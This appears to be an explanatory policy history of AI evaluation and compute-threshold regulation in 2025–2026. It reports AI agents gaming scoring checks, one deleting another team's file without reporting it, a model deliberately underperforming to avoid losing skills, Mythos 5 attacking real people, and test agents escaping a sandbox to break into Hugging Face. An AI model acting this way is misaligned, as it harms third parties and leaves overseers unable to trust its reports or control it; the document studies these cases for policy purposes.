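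Researchers can look for contamination by comparing a model's scores on public questions with its scores on questions it is unlikely to have seen. In *The SWE-Bench Illusion* (2025), Shanchao Liang and colleagues tested models this way on SWE-bench Verified, a popular benchmark in which models repair real bugs from public software projects. They showed models only a bug's description and asked which file contained the bug. Models were right up to 76% of the time on the benchmark's bugs but at most 53% of the time on bugs from projects outside it. The gap suggests that the models remembered something about the benchmark's projects. It doesn't prove that they had memorised the repairs, because the projects are well known and models could have learned their layout from ordinary online discussion.

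A lower score on new questions is better evidence of memorization when the new questions are as hard as the old ones. In 2024 Hugh Zhang and colleagues at Scale AI wrote about 1,200 new school mathematics problems to match a public set in style and difficulty. Some models' accuracy fell by up to 8% on the new problems, while the leading models did about equally well on both sets. More recently, *GPT-6 Astra*, an article by the Italian IT company noze, reports that OpenAI's model scored 100% on a benchmark of software attacks and 39% on a version rebuilt without historical vulnerabilities. Some of that drop may be due to memorization, but the rebuilt version may also be harder.

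Contamination makes a model look more capable than it is, so a legal threshold on the score would cover some models too early. Training can also lower a score. If a developer leaves dangerous biology out of the training data and the model ends up knowing less, its score and the danger both fall, which is what the rule is for. But no one can tell from the score alone whether a model knows less or has only learned to answer badly.

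### Cheating during the test

AI agents are models that carry out tasks with software tools. They sometimes pass the automated checks used to score them without doing the task properly. Researchers call this reward hacking because developers train agents by rewarding them for passing such checks.

Gray Swan, an AI security company, began publishing cheating rates in December 2026. Its *Frontier Hazard Tracker* gives the share of runs in which an agent cheated, averaged over 25 scenarios. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra had the lowest rate of the 20 models, at 0.8%. Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash had the highest, at 62.8% (Faisal, 2026, *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*). In one case, an agent that was supposed to free up storage space deleted a large file that another team was using and finished without reporting it.

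The margins of error are wide enough that the order of the best models is uncertain. Claude Opus 5.5's rate of 4.1%, for example, has an interval from 1.2% to 7.8%. But the difference between the top and bottom of the list is much too large to be due to chance. The developer alone doesn't explain it either, since Google's newer Gemini 4 Neon cheated in 8.0% of runs.

Cheating rates varied less in hacking tests run by the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body. The Next Web's *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* reports cheating rates of 9.1% for Claude Opus 4.7, 11.4% for GPT-5.5, 12.6% for GPT-5.6 Sol and 14.1% for GPT-5.4, over 475 runs each. AISI concluded that cheating depends substantially on how a developer trains a model, "and not just raw capability" (quoted in The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute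 tried to cheat*).

A cheating rate also depends on the test. METR found more cheating in GPT-5.6 Sol than in any other public model it had evaluated, but AISI measured a lower rate for it than for GPT-5.4. METR thinks the wording of the instructions affects how often a model cheats. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports experiments with about 20,000 agents, in which agents that rarely cheated alone did so 94% of the time after seeing a teammate's cheat accepted. A rate of 0.8% in Gray Swan's scenarios therefore doesn't guarantee a low rate elsewhere.

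Undetected cheating can greatly inflate a capability score. Kouremetis (2026), in *Every Model Cheats*, checked 1,518 attempts by 22 models at 23 hacking tasks. Under ordinary instructions, the models passed 41.5% of the time on average, but only 26.1% without cheating. Explicit warnings reduced cheating but did not end it, and four models cheated more often after a warning.

Even if evaluators detect every cheat, they have to decide how to count it. METR's attempt to measure the time horizon of GPT-5.6 Sol shows how much depends on that decision. R&D World reported the estimate with the cheating runs removed:

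| Treatment of runs with cheating | 50% time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failures (METR's usual rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Remove from the data | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as successes | More than 270 hours | Outside the reliable range |

A duty that began at one working month, or 167 hours, would apply to this model under the last rule but not the other two. Counting cheats as successes credits the model with work it didn't do, while counting them as failures may understate its ability, because it might have been able to finish the task honestly. METR did not consider any of the three figures a robust measurement.

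Cheating is also hard to detect. AISI used another AI model to look for it, and describes its rates as lower bounds because this monitor may have missed some cases. *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench* (Efroni, 2026) instead builds shortcuts into the tasks themselves, so that a program can detect when a model uses one. The count is reliable for these planted shortcuts, but a model may find others.

### Recognising a test

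A model that never cheats may still behave differently if it suspects it is being tested. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) includes results from pre-release tests of models. In 96% of runs in one test, a pre-release version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was being evaluated, according to a report on the Chinese news site 凤凰网, *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026).

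A model that suspects it is being tested may still behave as usual, so this figure doesn't mean that the model behaved differently in 96% of runs. Anthropic's investigation used a stricter definition, counting only cases in which the model's internal activity linked the suspicion to a choice it made. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) reports that 43% of the transcripts met this definition for Mythos 5.2, up from 36% for Claude Opus 5.5. cheema complains that Anthropic hardly estimated what effect the suspicion had. Readers of its safety report can't tell whether the model would behave better or worse in ordinary use, or by how much.

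Anthropic and AISI both found that Claude Mythos 5 was the most aggressive model they had tested and that newer models behaved better. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) describes their dispute over whether the improvement came from better training or from greater awareness of being tested, since the same test scores fit both explanations.

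A model's suspicion that it is being tested can also make its behaviour worse. During an AISI test in July 2026, Mythos 5 attempted an attack on real people who had nothing to do with the task. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) recreated the situation in simulations. The model often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that its targets were part of the test. It also frequently attacked in situations where it said, when asked directly, that real people would be harmed. The paper recommends that evaluators treat bad behaviour as important evidence even if the model's reasoning describes the situation as a simulation.

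That advice suggests treating good and bad results differently when such tests are used as triggers. A bad result can reasonably trigger new duties, because a developer can't dismiss it by saying the model thought the situation wasn't real. A good result is weaker grounds for lifting a duty if the model suspected a test in nearly every run. This problem is most serious for tests of how a model chooses to behave. On a test of ability, a model that suspects an evaluation still can't solve a problem that is beyond it, although it could fail one it can solve.

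### The four kinds of Goodhart failure

David Manheim and Scott Garrabrant distinguished four mechanisms behind Goodhart's law in 2018. Two later papers, *The Problem with Metrics is a Fundamental Problem for AI* (2020) and *Embedded Agency* (2019), restate the classification, and most of these cases fit it:

| Kind | Why the measure fails | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Regressional | The measure is only partly related to the goal, so selecting high scores also selects favourable errors | Publishing the best score of several identical models |
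| Extremal | A relation that holds in the normal range breaks down at extreme values | Optimising Llama 4 for conversation until its rating no longer matched what users thought of it |
| Causal | The measure and the goal usually rise together, but raising the measure doesn't raise the goal | Training on a benchmark's questions |
| Adversarial | Someone with a different aim manipulates the measure | Entering a special version for the ranking, or an agent fooling the program that scores it |

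Different kinds of failure need different remedies. A regulator can correct regressional error with arithmetic. If luck and real differences contribute equally to the variation between versions, the best estimate of the winner's true lead over the average is about half its measured lead. *Embedded Agency* calls regressional error the easiest kind to beat. It describes extremal failure as harder to anticipate, because behaviour can change sharply with little warning once optimisation goes beyond the familiar range.

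*On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (El-Mhamdi and Hoang, 2024) shows mathematically that the harm from optimizing a measure depends on how often very large errors occur. When large gaps between the measure and the goal are common enough, the highest scores come mainly from error, and optimizing the measure further can worsen results on the real goal. A leaked test can produce such a gap because it may give a mediocre model nearly full marks.

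A model's awareness of being tested doesn't fit neatly into the table. The failure is adversarial if the model behaves well in order to pass. But a model might also respond differently to artificial situations without that aim, which is closer to extremal failure because the test conditions make its behaviour a poor predictor of what it will do in ordinary use. More realistic tests would probably fix the second problem but might not fix the first, and evaluators often can't tell which has occurred.

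### Private questions, outside evaluators and real targets

Keeping questions secret is the usual defence against contamination, and Gray Swan does this with its benchmarks. This works less well when the developer runs the model on its own computers, because the evaluator has to send the questions there. Singh and colleagues note that such developers could collect every request the Arena sent to their models. Secrecy also doesn't prevent repeated attempts. Meta could compare 27 versions on the Arena even though visitors could type new questions every day.

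Outside evaluators remove some conflicts of interest, but the terms of their access matter. METR's staff reviewed part of Anthropic's August 2026 report on the risks of its models. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) state that they relied solely on Anthropic's internal version of that report and that the company could have vetoed the review or removed any part of it. Anthropic removed nothing, and METR expected different terms in future. Gray Swan pays for its public tests itself but also sells private evaluations to AI developers. Neither arrangement shows that the results are wrong. A regulator who wanted to base duties on such results would still need evaluators who choose the tests, see the raw data and publish without the developer's permission.

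Irregular, a security company, tests models on goals such as breaking into a system in which nobody has planted a weakness. Results on real targets like these are the hardest to dismiss, because there is no prepared solution to memorise and an evaluator can verify whether the model reached the goal. According to Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, the model succeeded at 63% of the easy challenges, 30% of the medium ones and 39% of the hard ones, compared with 14%, 15% and 17% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Neither solved any in the hardest group. The difficulty labels seem unreliable, since both models did better on "hard" challenges than on "medium" ones, but GPT-6 Astra did much better than its predecessor in the other three groups.

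Events outside any benchmark can be even stronger evidence. When OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models, in July 2026, the break-in itself proved that they could. But such evidence arrives after the harm, and a model that hasn't broken into anything may still be able to. Tests on real systems under controlled conditions can provide evidence before any harm is done, but they take a lot of experts' time.

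### Competition and regulation

The clearest responses to regulation earlier in this history involve hardware, such as the chips Nvidia designed to fit under export limits. The responses to AI tests have causes other than regulation. Companies entered many versions of their models in Chatbot Arena and tuned models to benchmarks to attract customers and publicity. Contamination is often accidental. Agents cheat because their training rewarded passing checks.

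None of these cases shows a developer lowering a test score to avoid a legal duty, but developers have had little occasion to do so. The American and European laws set their numerical thresholds on training compute, and California's law had been in force for only eleven months by December 2026. Developers also keep most of their training figures secret, so outsiders would struggle to tell whether a company had kept a model small because of the law or to save money.

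In December 2024 Apollo Research, which tests AI systems for deception, examined how Claude 3.5 Sonnet would respond to a score threshold. It gave the model multiplication problems and access to a document describing what would happen after the test. The model got 99% right when the document gave it a reason to do well, but 34% when the document stated that a score above 50% would lead to the removal of its mathematical skills. Apollo staged the situation, and multiplication is harmless, so the result shows only that a model can respond to a threshold in this way. The capability thresholds in company safety policies create a similar incentive for developers that test their own models.

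## The dispute over the training-compute line in 2026

In July 2026, just over six months after California's transparency act took effect, an incident of the kind its sponsors had feared occurred while OpenAI was testing how well its models could hack. The models were supposed to stay inside a sandbox, an isolated set of computers, but two of them got out, reached the internet and broke into Hugging Face. KQED explained that OpenAI had told the models to hack, but not to break into another company's servers. METR investigated and found that about 700 agents (running copies of the models) had joined the attack, and that their main aim was apparently to learn how OpenAI scored the test.

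Hugging Face noticed and stopped the intrusion days before OpenAI connected it with its own testing. OpenAI then disclosed it, and Anthropic and Meta soon reported similar escapes. California's act requires developers to report critical safety incidents, but the state said the Hugging Face intrusion didn't meet the reporting threshold (Pho, 2026, *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks*).

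The public lost little by this because OpenAI published the facts anyway. But *Trust but Verify* (Singer and colleagues, 2026), a report for the Carnegie Endowment, explains that the act's main purpose is to produce evidence about AI risks for later laws. In the act's first major case, that evidence became available because OpenAI chose to share it. If OpenAI had kept quiet, Hugging Face would have known that someone had broken in, but perhaps not who.

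### Which condition failed

A "reporting threshold" could refer to the compute used to train a model or to the harm the model did, and people who want to change the law have given different explanations of where it falls short. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, faulted the compute threshold of 10^26 FLOP, according to *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (凤凰网, 2026). OpenAI instead asked California to change which stages of development and kinds of conduct the law covers. *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* (Constantin, 2026) cites Politico's report that the break-in fell outside the existing disclosure and enforcement rules, which fits either explanation.

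The act, reproduced in LegiScan's *Bill Text*, lists four kinds of critical safety incident. Two require death or bodily injury, one resulting from someone gaining access to a frontier model's parameters and the other from the developer losing control of the model. The third is harm from a catastrophic risk that has come about, which means more than 50 people killed or seriously injured, or more than $1 billion in damage. The fourth requires no injury and covers a frontier model that deceives its developer to subvert the developer's controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially greater catastrophic risk. It doesn't apply to an evaluation designed to bring out that behaviour.

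No injuries or damage on that scale followed the break-in, so only the fourth kind could apply. It arguably did, because the agents had left the sandbox and exchanged messages on a board OpenAI hadn't authorised, and OpenAI had designed the evaluation to bring out hacking, not deception of OpenAI. But leaving a sandbox isn't necessarily deception, and a developer has a lot of room to argue about what materially increases catastrophic risk. So the break-in probably failed the test of harm, whatever the models' training compute.

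It may also have failed the compute test. If the models took less than 10^26 operations to train, the act would not have required a report even if people had died. McCandlish may be right, but he also said Anthropic doesn't know how much compute other developers use, so his explanation must depend on someone else's information about OpenAI's models.

The stage of development is the least likely reason. Developers do not have to publish a report on a model until they release the model, but the rule on incidents has no general exemption for unreleased models. The act does not, however, require developers to watch for such incidents during training and testing.

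OpenAI, which had opposed the act, asked California in August to add that duty. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents*, also reported the request. Under OpenAI's proposal, a serious incident would include conduct that "could bypass a third party's security controls" and expose that party's confidential information. This would cover the Hugging Face break-in without anyone being hurt. It would still apply only to frontier models, though, and Anthropic's proposal to lower the compute threshold would leave the definition of an incident alone. The table shows what each change would probably have done in July, setting aside the argument about deception:

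| Change to the act | If the models took more than 10^26 FLOP | If they took between 10^25 and 10^26 FLOP |
|---|---|---|
| None | No report required | No report required |
| Threshold lowered to 10^25 | No report required | No report required |
| OpenAI's definition of an incident | Report required | No report required |
| Both | Report required | Report required |

The Hugging Face break-in is weaker evidence against the 10^26 threshold than McCandlish suggests. Lowering the threshold would have helped only if the definition had also been broader.

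State senator Scott Wiener, who wrote the act, thinks Governor Newsom should have signed Wiener's earlier bill, SB 1047, instead (Pho's article covers both). Wiener has a good case on the definition of an incident. SB 1047 would have required a report within 72 hours of any incident that demonstrably increased the risk of critical harm, for example because a model acted on its own in a way no user had asked for. The break-in would very likely have qualified. But SB 1047 also used a threshold of 10^26 operations, and added a training-cost threshold of $100 million, so it would have missed a smaller model too.

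An earlier version of the present act would have covered models below the compute threshold. According to a September 2025 analysis for the California Assembly, legislators narrowed the bill to meet opponents' concerns by excluding those models and removing the Attorney General's power to make adjustments by regulation. A regulator with that power could perhaps have acted within months of the break-in, but now the legislature has to pass an amendment.

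Although OpenAI had no reporting duty, California Attorney General Rob Bonta sued the company on 16 November, arguing that its lack of safeguards had led to the hack (LAist, *California is suing OpenAI over its ‘rogue’ AI agent hack*, 2026). However, the state can only sue if it hears about an incident, and without a reporting duty it may not.

### The state's recommendations in November

Two days after the lawsuit, California published *AI Safety in 2026 and Beyond*, a report Newsom had ordered. The Government Operations Agency wrote it with advice from four outside experts and the state's emergency office. The Governor of California's announcement, *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026), cites dozens of recent incidents in which models escaped tests and exploited weaknesses on outside platforms.

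The report recommends that the state set baseline standards for "all AI companies" and that independent testers examine models at every stage of training, development and deployment. It also recommends wider incident reporting and powers to order an emergency shutdown and to cap AI systems' self-improvement. None of the recommendations in the announcement specifies a compute threshold. Under them, the law would depend much less on a model's size and more on what outside testers find.

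Such a system could still need a compute threshold. "All AI companies" might include a six-person firm that adapts an open model to answer calls for a dentist's office, and nobody would send testers to observe its training. Someone has to decide which training runs warrant testers before there is a model to test, and Heim and Koessler intended a count of operations for that purpose. The recommendations therefore don't settle whether 10^26 is the right number.

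### What Anthropic disclosed

On 4 December McCandlish said that outsiders had overestimated how much computing Anthropic uses. He said that most of the Claude models the company released in 2026, including some that had advanced the state of the art, took less than 10^26 operations to train, and that many took considerably less. According to *backslashN's Shortform*, a forum discussion (backslashN, 2026), he later clarified that the figure includes training after pre-training, such as reinforcement learning. California's count includes that training too, so his statement can be compared fairly directly with the law.

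He didn't give a count for any individual model or identify the ones below 10^26. It is unclear whether the totals include the computing used to produce artificial training data, or to train a larger model that a smaller Claude learned from. His "most" may well not include the strongest models. In the same forum discussion, Vladimir Nesov, who writes detailed estimates of training runs, guesses that Claude Fable, Mythos and probably Opus 5.5 were above the threshold, and that Opus 4.5 to 4.8 were below it.

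Nesov had earlier estimated that the Opus 4 models took about 3 × 10^26 operations to train. If the true figure was below 10^26, that estimate was at least three times too high. A careful outsider could therefore be wrong about whether the law covered some of the most widely used models in the world. The act's mandatory public reports don't have to include the number of operations, and companies usually keep it secret. A compute threshold is attractive partly because an inspector with the right records can verify the count. In this case, the first public indication of whether Claude was above the threshold came from one of the company's founders, eleven months after the act took effect.

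McCandlish's statement matters even for a company that clearly counts as a large frontier developer. Such a company must still publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks, but the act's incident rule covers only frontier models, and a Claude model trained with 8 × 10^25 operations isn't one. If that model caused a disaster, the rule would not require Anthropic to report it. New York's law, which applies from January 2027, has the same gap because it uses the same threshold.

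When Anthropic supported California's bill in 2025, it called 10^26 a starting point. Since June 2026 it has proposed 10^25 for models from large developers. McCandlish expects this to affect Anthropic more than most of its competitors, because the company believes that it trains more efficiently and so has more models between the two numbers. He considers that reasonable. (A claim to be more efficient than one's competitors is also good advertising, and Anthropic has published nothing that would let anyone check it.)

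### A hundredfold gap, or less than tenfold

David Sacks, a venture capitalist who had advised President Trump on AI, objected to the lower number before McCandlish's disclosure. In October he criticized a bill circulating in Congress that he said Anthropic had written. He wrote that some of its ideas could be reasonable if limited to true frontier companies, but that as drafted it "will eventually sweep in most of Silicon Valley" (quoted in 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026)).

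Sacks repeated the objection on 30 November, after Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for federal legislation. EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs* reports that he put the leading models at around 10²⁷ operations, about a hundred times the proposed threshold. He argued that rules designed for those models would then apply to much weaker ones. Small companies and independent developers would find the costs harder to bear than well-funded laboratories, so in his view the law would strengthen the companies it was meant to restrain.

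Sacks's figure and McCandlish's statement can both be correct, because a few of the largest runs may be near 10^27 FLOP while most Claude models are below 10^26. Nesov guesses that the run Anthropic has postponed until January 2027 would take about 1.5 × 10^27, which would fit Sacks's figure. But Sacks equates the largest runs with the most capable models. Some of the models that advanced the state of the art in 2026 used between 10^25 and 10^26, so a threshold near 10^27 would have missed them.

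### How much progress came from better methods

If developers get most of their progress from larger training runs, a threshold that excludes smaller runs does little harm. McCandlish says much of recent progress came from better algorithms instead. He also expects progress to speed up as AI systems do more of the research on algorithms, even if training runs don't grow much.

Anthropic published some evidence on the same day in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026). It gives the company's figures for pretraining loss, which measures how badly a model predicts text before any reinforcement learning. Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet had almost the same loss but scored 130, 133 and 140 on Anthropic's internal capability index, according to Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's*. OpenAI's GPT-4.5 had a lower loss than its reasoning model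 o3 but scored 137 on the index, while o3 scored 149.

These comparisons show that later training, and the extra computing that reasoning models use when they answer, can matter more than another round of pre-training. They don't show how much of the improvement is due to algorithms, because reinforcement learning also takes computing, which the American laws count. The two companies also measure loss on different data. All five models date from 2025 or earlier, so they provide little evidence about 2026.

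Nesov guesses that new methods made each operation in pre-training worth about three times as much in 2026. Anson Ho and colleagues' older estimate, that the computing needed for a given ability halves every eight months, implies a factor of 2.8 a year. The agreement is encouraging, though Nesov's figure is only a guess. If Claude Fable 5 took 3 × 10^26 operations, the figure Nesov uses, an equally capable model would take about 10^26 with the new methods. At the rate Ho and colleagues estimated, the computing needed would fall to 10^25 after another 27 months. A threshold of 10^25 rather than 10^26 would therefore keep models of that ability covered by the law for a little over two years longer, or less if McCandlish is right that progress will accelerate.

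That may be long enough for a transparency law, since legislators can change the number again. The problem is more serious for the proposed treaties that depend on finding every large cluster of chips. A developer that needs 20,000 H100 chips for a run of 10^26 operations needs only 2,000 for a run of 10^25 in the same time, and 2,000 chips are much easier to hide. In the forum discussion, backslashN called Anthropic's disclosure "really bad news" for such agreements. Nesov replied that this depends on how much computing the dangerous abilities need, and that matching the strongest current models would still take 10^26 operations or more.

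Developing better algorithms also takes computing. Epoch AI estimated that most of the computing OpenAI used for research in 2024 went into experiments rather than the final training of the models it released. A company finds a method that cuts the computing needed for a run by a factor of three partly by trying many that don't. McCandlish agrees that computing remains essential to AI research. But the connection between a model's abilities and the size of the single training run that the law counts has weakened.

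### Whether developers stayed below the threshold on purpose

No AI developer is known to have kept a training run below 10^26 operations to avoid a legal duty, and in Anthropic's case the incentive seems weak. A smaller model is cheaper to train and to run, and the running cost matters more to a company answering billions of requests. Under California's law, staying below the threshold spares Anthropic from publishing a short report, less detailed than the ones it publishes anyway, and from reporting certain disasters. Anthropic also announced where its models stood and asked for a lower threshold, which a company trying to escape these duties would be unlikely to do.

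Other developers haven't published comparable figures. If they did, outsiders could check for signs that developers were avoiding the threshold. Developers who do this tend to stop just short of it, so their models would cluster between, say, 8 × 10^25 and 10^26, with few just above. The Washington police's figures for the value of stolen goods showed this pattern, and so did Nvidia's H20, which scored just under the limit. McCandlish's remark that many models used considerably less than 10^26 suggests that Anthropic's don't cluster there. But nobody outside the companies can look up how much compute a training run used, whereas reporters could find the H20's score in its published specifications.

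Companies would have a stronger incentive to stay below 10^26 operations if California also used that threshold for independent testing or a shutdown requirement. A company might then accept a slightly worse model to stay under it, much as British carmakers accepted engines with a longer stroke.

### Who would pay for a lower threshold

Sacks is right that start-ups can reach 10^25 operations. If a dollar now buys twice as much computing as when Heim and Koessler made their 2024 estimate, a training run of that size costs about $3.5 million, which an ordinary round of venture funding would cover. "Most of Silicon Valley" still seems a large exaggeration for the next few years. Kumar and Manning's median forecast was 165 models above 10^25 worldwide by the end of 2028, and some companies would own many of them. Developers who sell in Europe already face duties at 10^25.

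For those start-ups, the most important question is which duties begin at 10^25. Suppose the full set costs a company $2 million a year. That would be 10% of revenue for a start-up that earns $20 million, but 0.4% for a company that earns $500 million. This supports Sacks's argument about fixed costs and qualifies McCandlish's expectation that a lower threshold would affect Anthropic more than most other developers. Anthropic might have more models covered than most of them, yet the expense could still be very small relative to its revenue.

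A revenue test removes most of this difference. If California lowered its threshold to 10^25 and changed nothing else, a start-up just above it would have to file only the short report and the incident reports. Anthropic's proposal is also for large developers. If the bill in Congress has a similar test, most of Sacks's complaint about start-ups doesn't apply to it.

It doesn't fully answer the objection. A retailer or software company that earns $2 billion a year and trains one modest model would owe the same duties as OpenAI. Sacks may have had such companies in mind when he contrasted the bill's reach with "true frontier companies". A start-up whose revenue grew enough would also owe the full duties, even if its models remained far behind the best.

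The larger weakness of a revenue test is that it can miss companies with capable models. Revenue measures what a company can afford, and has little to do with what its models can do. Safe Superintelligence, which OpenAI's former chief scientist founded in 2024, raised billions of dollars before it had anything to sell. California's legislators acknowledged in the act's findings that models from smaller companies might one day pose significant catastrophic risk (ETO AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025 (Artificial intelligence models* (2025)), but they still raised the revenue threshold from $100 million to $500 million while the bill was before them.

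A threshold of 10^25 is easiest to defend for incident reports, with or without a revenue test. A developer whose models never break into anyone's servers has nothing to report, so the duty costs a careful start-up very little. OpenAI's proposal to make developers monitor every model during training would cost more, because they would have to build the monitoring and review what it finds. A revenue test makes more sense for that duty.

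## Other quantities proposed as triggers, 2025 to 2026

Lowering California's threshold to 10^25 operations would change the number but keep the unit. Other proposals since 2025 would replace training compute or add a second quantity alongside it, but regulators would usually lose early warning. *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* (2025) explains that while larger pre-training runs were the main source of progress, regulators could track purchases of chips and energy to see who was about to build an advanced model, and could roughly predict its abilities. Most of the alternatives can only be measured later, or describe something other than the model.

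Governor Newsom requested *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* in September 2024, the month he vetoed SB 1047. In it, Bommasani, Singer and colleagues (2025) sorted possible thresholds into four groups, based on the developer (such as its number of employees), the cost of building the model (including training compute), the model itself (such as its benchmark results) or its impact (such as its number of users). They preferred compute to other measures of cost, ideally combined with another measure, and advised policymakers to be ready to replace a metric as well as update the threshold set on it. They were sceptical of general measures of a developer's size, because a small company can build a very capable model and a huge one may only be starting to try.

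### The company instead of the model

Three weeks later, Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025) argued for the opposite in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, a paper for the Carnegie Endowment. They want frontier AI laws to cover large developers as companies, instead of particular models or uses. A company's yearly spending on AI research and development could serve as the trigger.

One decision would then settle the legal status of everything the company does. The company would have to report incidents involving any of its models, including those below California's compute threshold. The law could also cover work that isn't tied to a single model, such as protecting research secrets or supervising AI agents inside the company.

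Research spending tracks AI development better than revenue, the measure California uses to decide which companies have heavier duties. A threshold of $1 billion a year would cover a company like Safe Superintelligence once it spent enough of the money it has raised, but not a large retailer with a $20 million AI team. Each company's accountants would calculate its spending, with some freedom over which engineers to count as AI researchers. However, research tax credits give them a reason to report a higher figure, and an auditor could compare what the company told the tax authorities with what it told the AI regulator.

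A spending test misses people who get a capable model cheaply. Anyone can download an open model and modify it, and a company that distils a competitor's model avoids much of the research cost.

Dollar thresholds also allow more computing over time, because computing gets cheaper. The California Legislature's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier AI Act (SB 1047)* would have set a $10 million cost threshold for fine-tuning, adjusted each year for inflation. If a dollar buys twice as much computing every two years, $10 million pays for four times as much fine-tuning after four years, even before any increase for inflation.

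### Counting users

The European Commission can already consider a model's reach when it decides whether to classify a model below the compute threshold as having systemic risk. The criteria in Annex XIII of the EU AI Act include the number of registered users, and a model is presumed to have a high impact on the EU market once at least 10,000 registered business users in the EU have access to it. The Commission also considers the number of parameters, the training data, the training compute, the kinds of input and output (biological sequences, for example), benchmark results, the model's autonomy and the tools it can use. The annex gives no weights, so officials have to decide in each case how to weigh criteria as different as autonomy and number of users.

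A developer can count registered users from its own records, and the count gives some indication of how many people a fault could affect, but it can mislead. A model that 10,000 bakeries use to write menus meets the threshold for business users, while a model that one bank uses to decide loans for five million people has only one business user. The count also misses people who run a downloaded model on their own computers, because they don't have to register. A model that a company uses only internally has no outside users, yet the agents that broke into Hugging Face came from an internal test.

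### Waiting for a demonstration of danger

A law could instead impose duties when a model shows a dangerous ability in a test, as company safety policies do. Representative Whitesides's office describes a Self-Improving AI Monitoring Act, under which federal evaluators would test frontier models before release to see whether they can do AI research on their own. The evaluators could also ask developers for internal measurements, including estimates of how much work AI completed without human review. Although the developer still produces these figures, they come from its daily work, so a model that recognises tests is less likely to distort them.

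Another bill describes the forbidden ability in words alone. The *Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act Release Summary*, from Senator Bernie Sanders's office, defines superintelligence partly as AI that equals or exceeds people's mental abilities across "a broad range of domains or tasks". The definition also covers systems that someone could easily modify to do this, and systems able to plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity. A court might find that models on sale in 2026 already qualify, since they match skilled people at many kinds of programming, mathematics and exams, or it might read "broad range" so strictly that no model qualifies for years. The disempowerment criterion is closer to what the sponsors fear, but nobody could safely test for it fully.

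Capability tests can catch a small model that falls below every size threshold, but only if someone tests it for the right capability. Evaluators can't test every model, so they would probably use compute or company size to choose which ones to test first.

### How a company divides its computing

In July 2026, more than a thousand employees of frontier AI companies signed an open letter about pacing, which means controlling how soon more capable models appear. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the technical and legal tools to do this. Within about a week, *How to pace the US frontier* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) proposed rules based on what a company does with its chips.

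In the main example, a company must use at least 70% of its computing to serve outside customers and at least 25% for safety research that it publishes. This leaves at most 5% for secret work on better models. Auditors would check only that the company had published the code and results from the 25%, without having to judge whether each project was really about safety. A company that used this computing to make its models more capable would be giving its methods to competitors. That should discourage cheating, but if a company cheated anyway, its methods would spread to everyone. The government would use a measure such as the ECI to check whether progress had slowed, and would adjust the percentages.

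The same proposal also includes limits based on time and risk. Companies could use a model for AI research only if it had finished training at least nine months earlier. Outside assessors would estimate the risk each company creates, which could be limited to, for example, a 1% existential risk per month. A company that stayed at that limit for a year would create a risk of about 11%. Lifland and colleagues consider a risk limit the best system in principle, but admit that it depends on subjective judgements and would be easier for a bad government to abuse.

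### How one project changes the percentage

Dean and Larsen, two of the proposal's authors, later worked out the accounting in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (2026). A company would log each job's chip-hours, who ran it, and what model and data it used. People and AI classifiers would then sort the jobs into capabilities research and everything else. The company might publish the shares every two weeks, and an outside auditor would verify them. In their example of a company without pacing, capabilities research takes 66% of computing, including 2% for customer conversations that the company later trains on. With pacing, it takes 20%, and serving customers takes 51%.

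The percentage depends on many small decisions about what to count. A company with 30,000 H100 chips has about 10 million chip-hours in two weeks. Suppose a law caps capabilities research at 20%, and the company uses 400,000 chip-hours to train a model to find security flaws in software. This work protects customers but also makes the model a better programmer. Another 700,000 chip-hours go unused because chips are idle or under repair.

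| How the company counts | Capabilities hours | Total hours | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Security project is capabilities research | 2.3 million | 10 million | 23.0% |
| Security project is safety research | 1.9 million | 10 million | 19.0% |
| Security project is safety research, idle chips left out | 1.9 million | 9.3 million | 20.4% |

The company breaks the law in the first and third rows and obeys it in the second, although its chips did the same work in all three. Dean and Larsen would count anything that improves capabilities, even if it also improves safety, which gives the 23%. Westover and Sheffield (2026), in *How should we define “capabilities activities” for the purpose of pacing?*, also prefer to count too much rather than too little. They point out that the simplest definition would treat everything an AI company does as capabilities work. That definition would be almost impossible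 to evade, but a strict cap would then prevent a company from using the rest of its chips for safety research or to serve customers.

To make relabelling riskier, the company would also have to publish descriptions of perhaps 30 projects it had not classified as capabilities, chosen at random in proportion to their computing hours. If the security project accounted for 400,000 of the 2 million hours in this group, the chance that all 30 draws missed it would be 0.8^30, or about one in 800. Splitting it into ten smaller projects wouldn't hide the work, because together they would have the same chance of being drawn. An auditor would almost certainly see the project but would still have to decide how to classify it.

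Dean and Larsen think their basic method would fail against companies determined to get around it, for example by running research on computers the log doesn't cover. They estimate that stronger auditing could limit the error to about 6%. If that means percentage points, a company reporting 20% might be using 26%.

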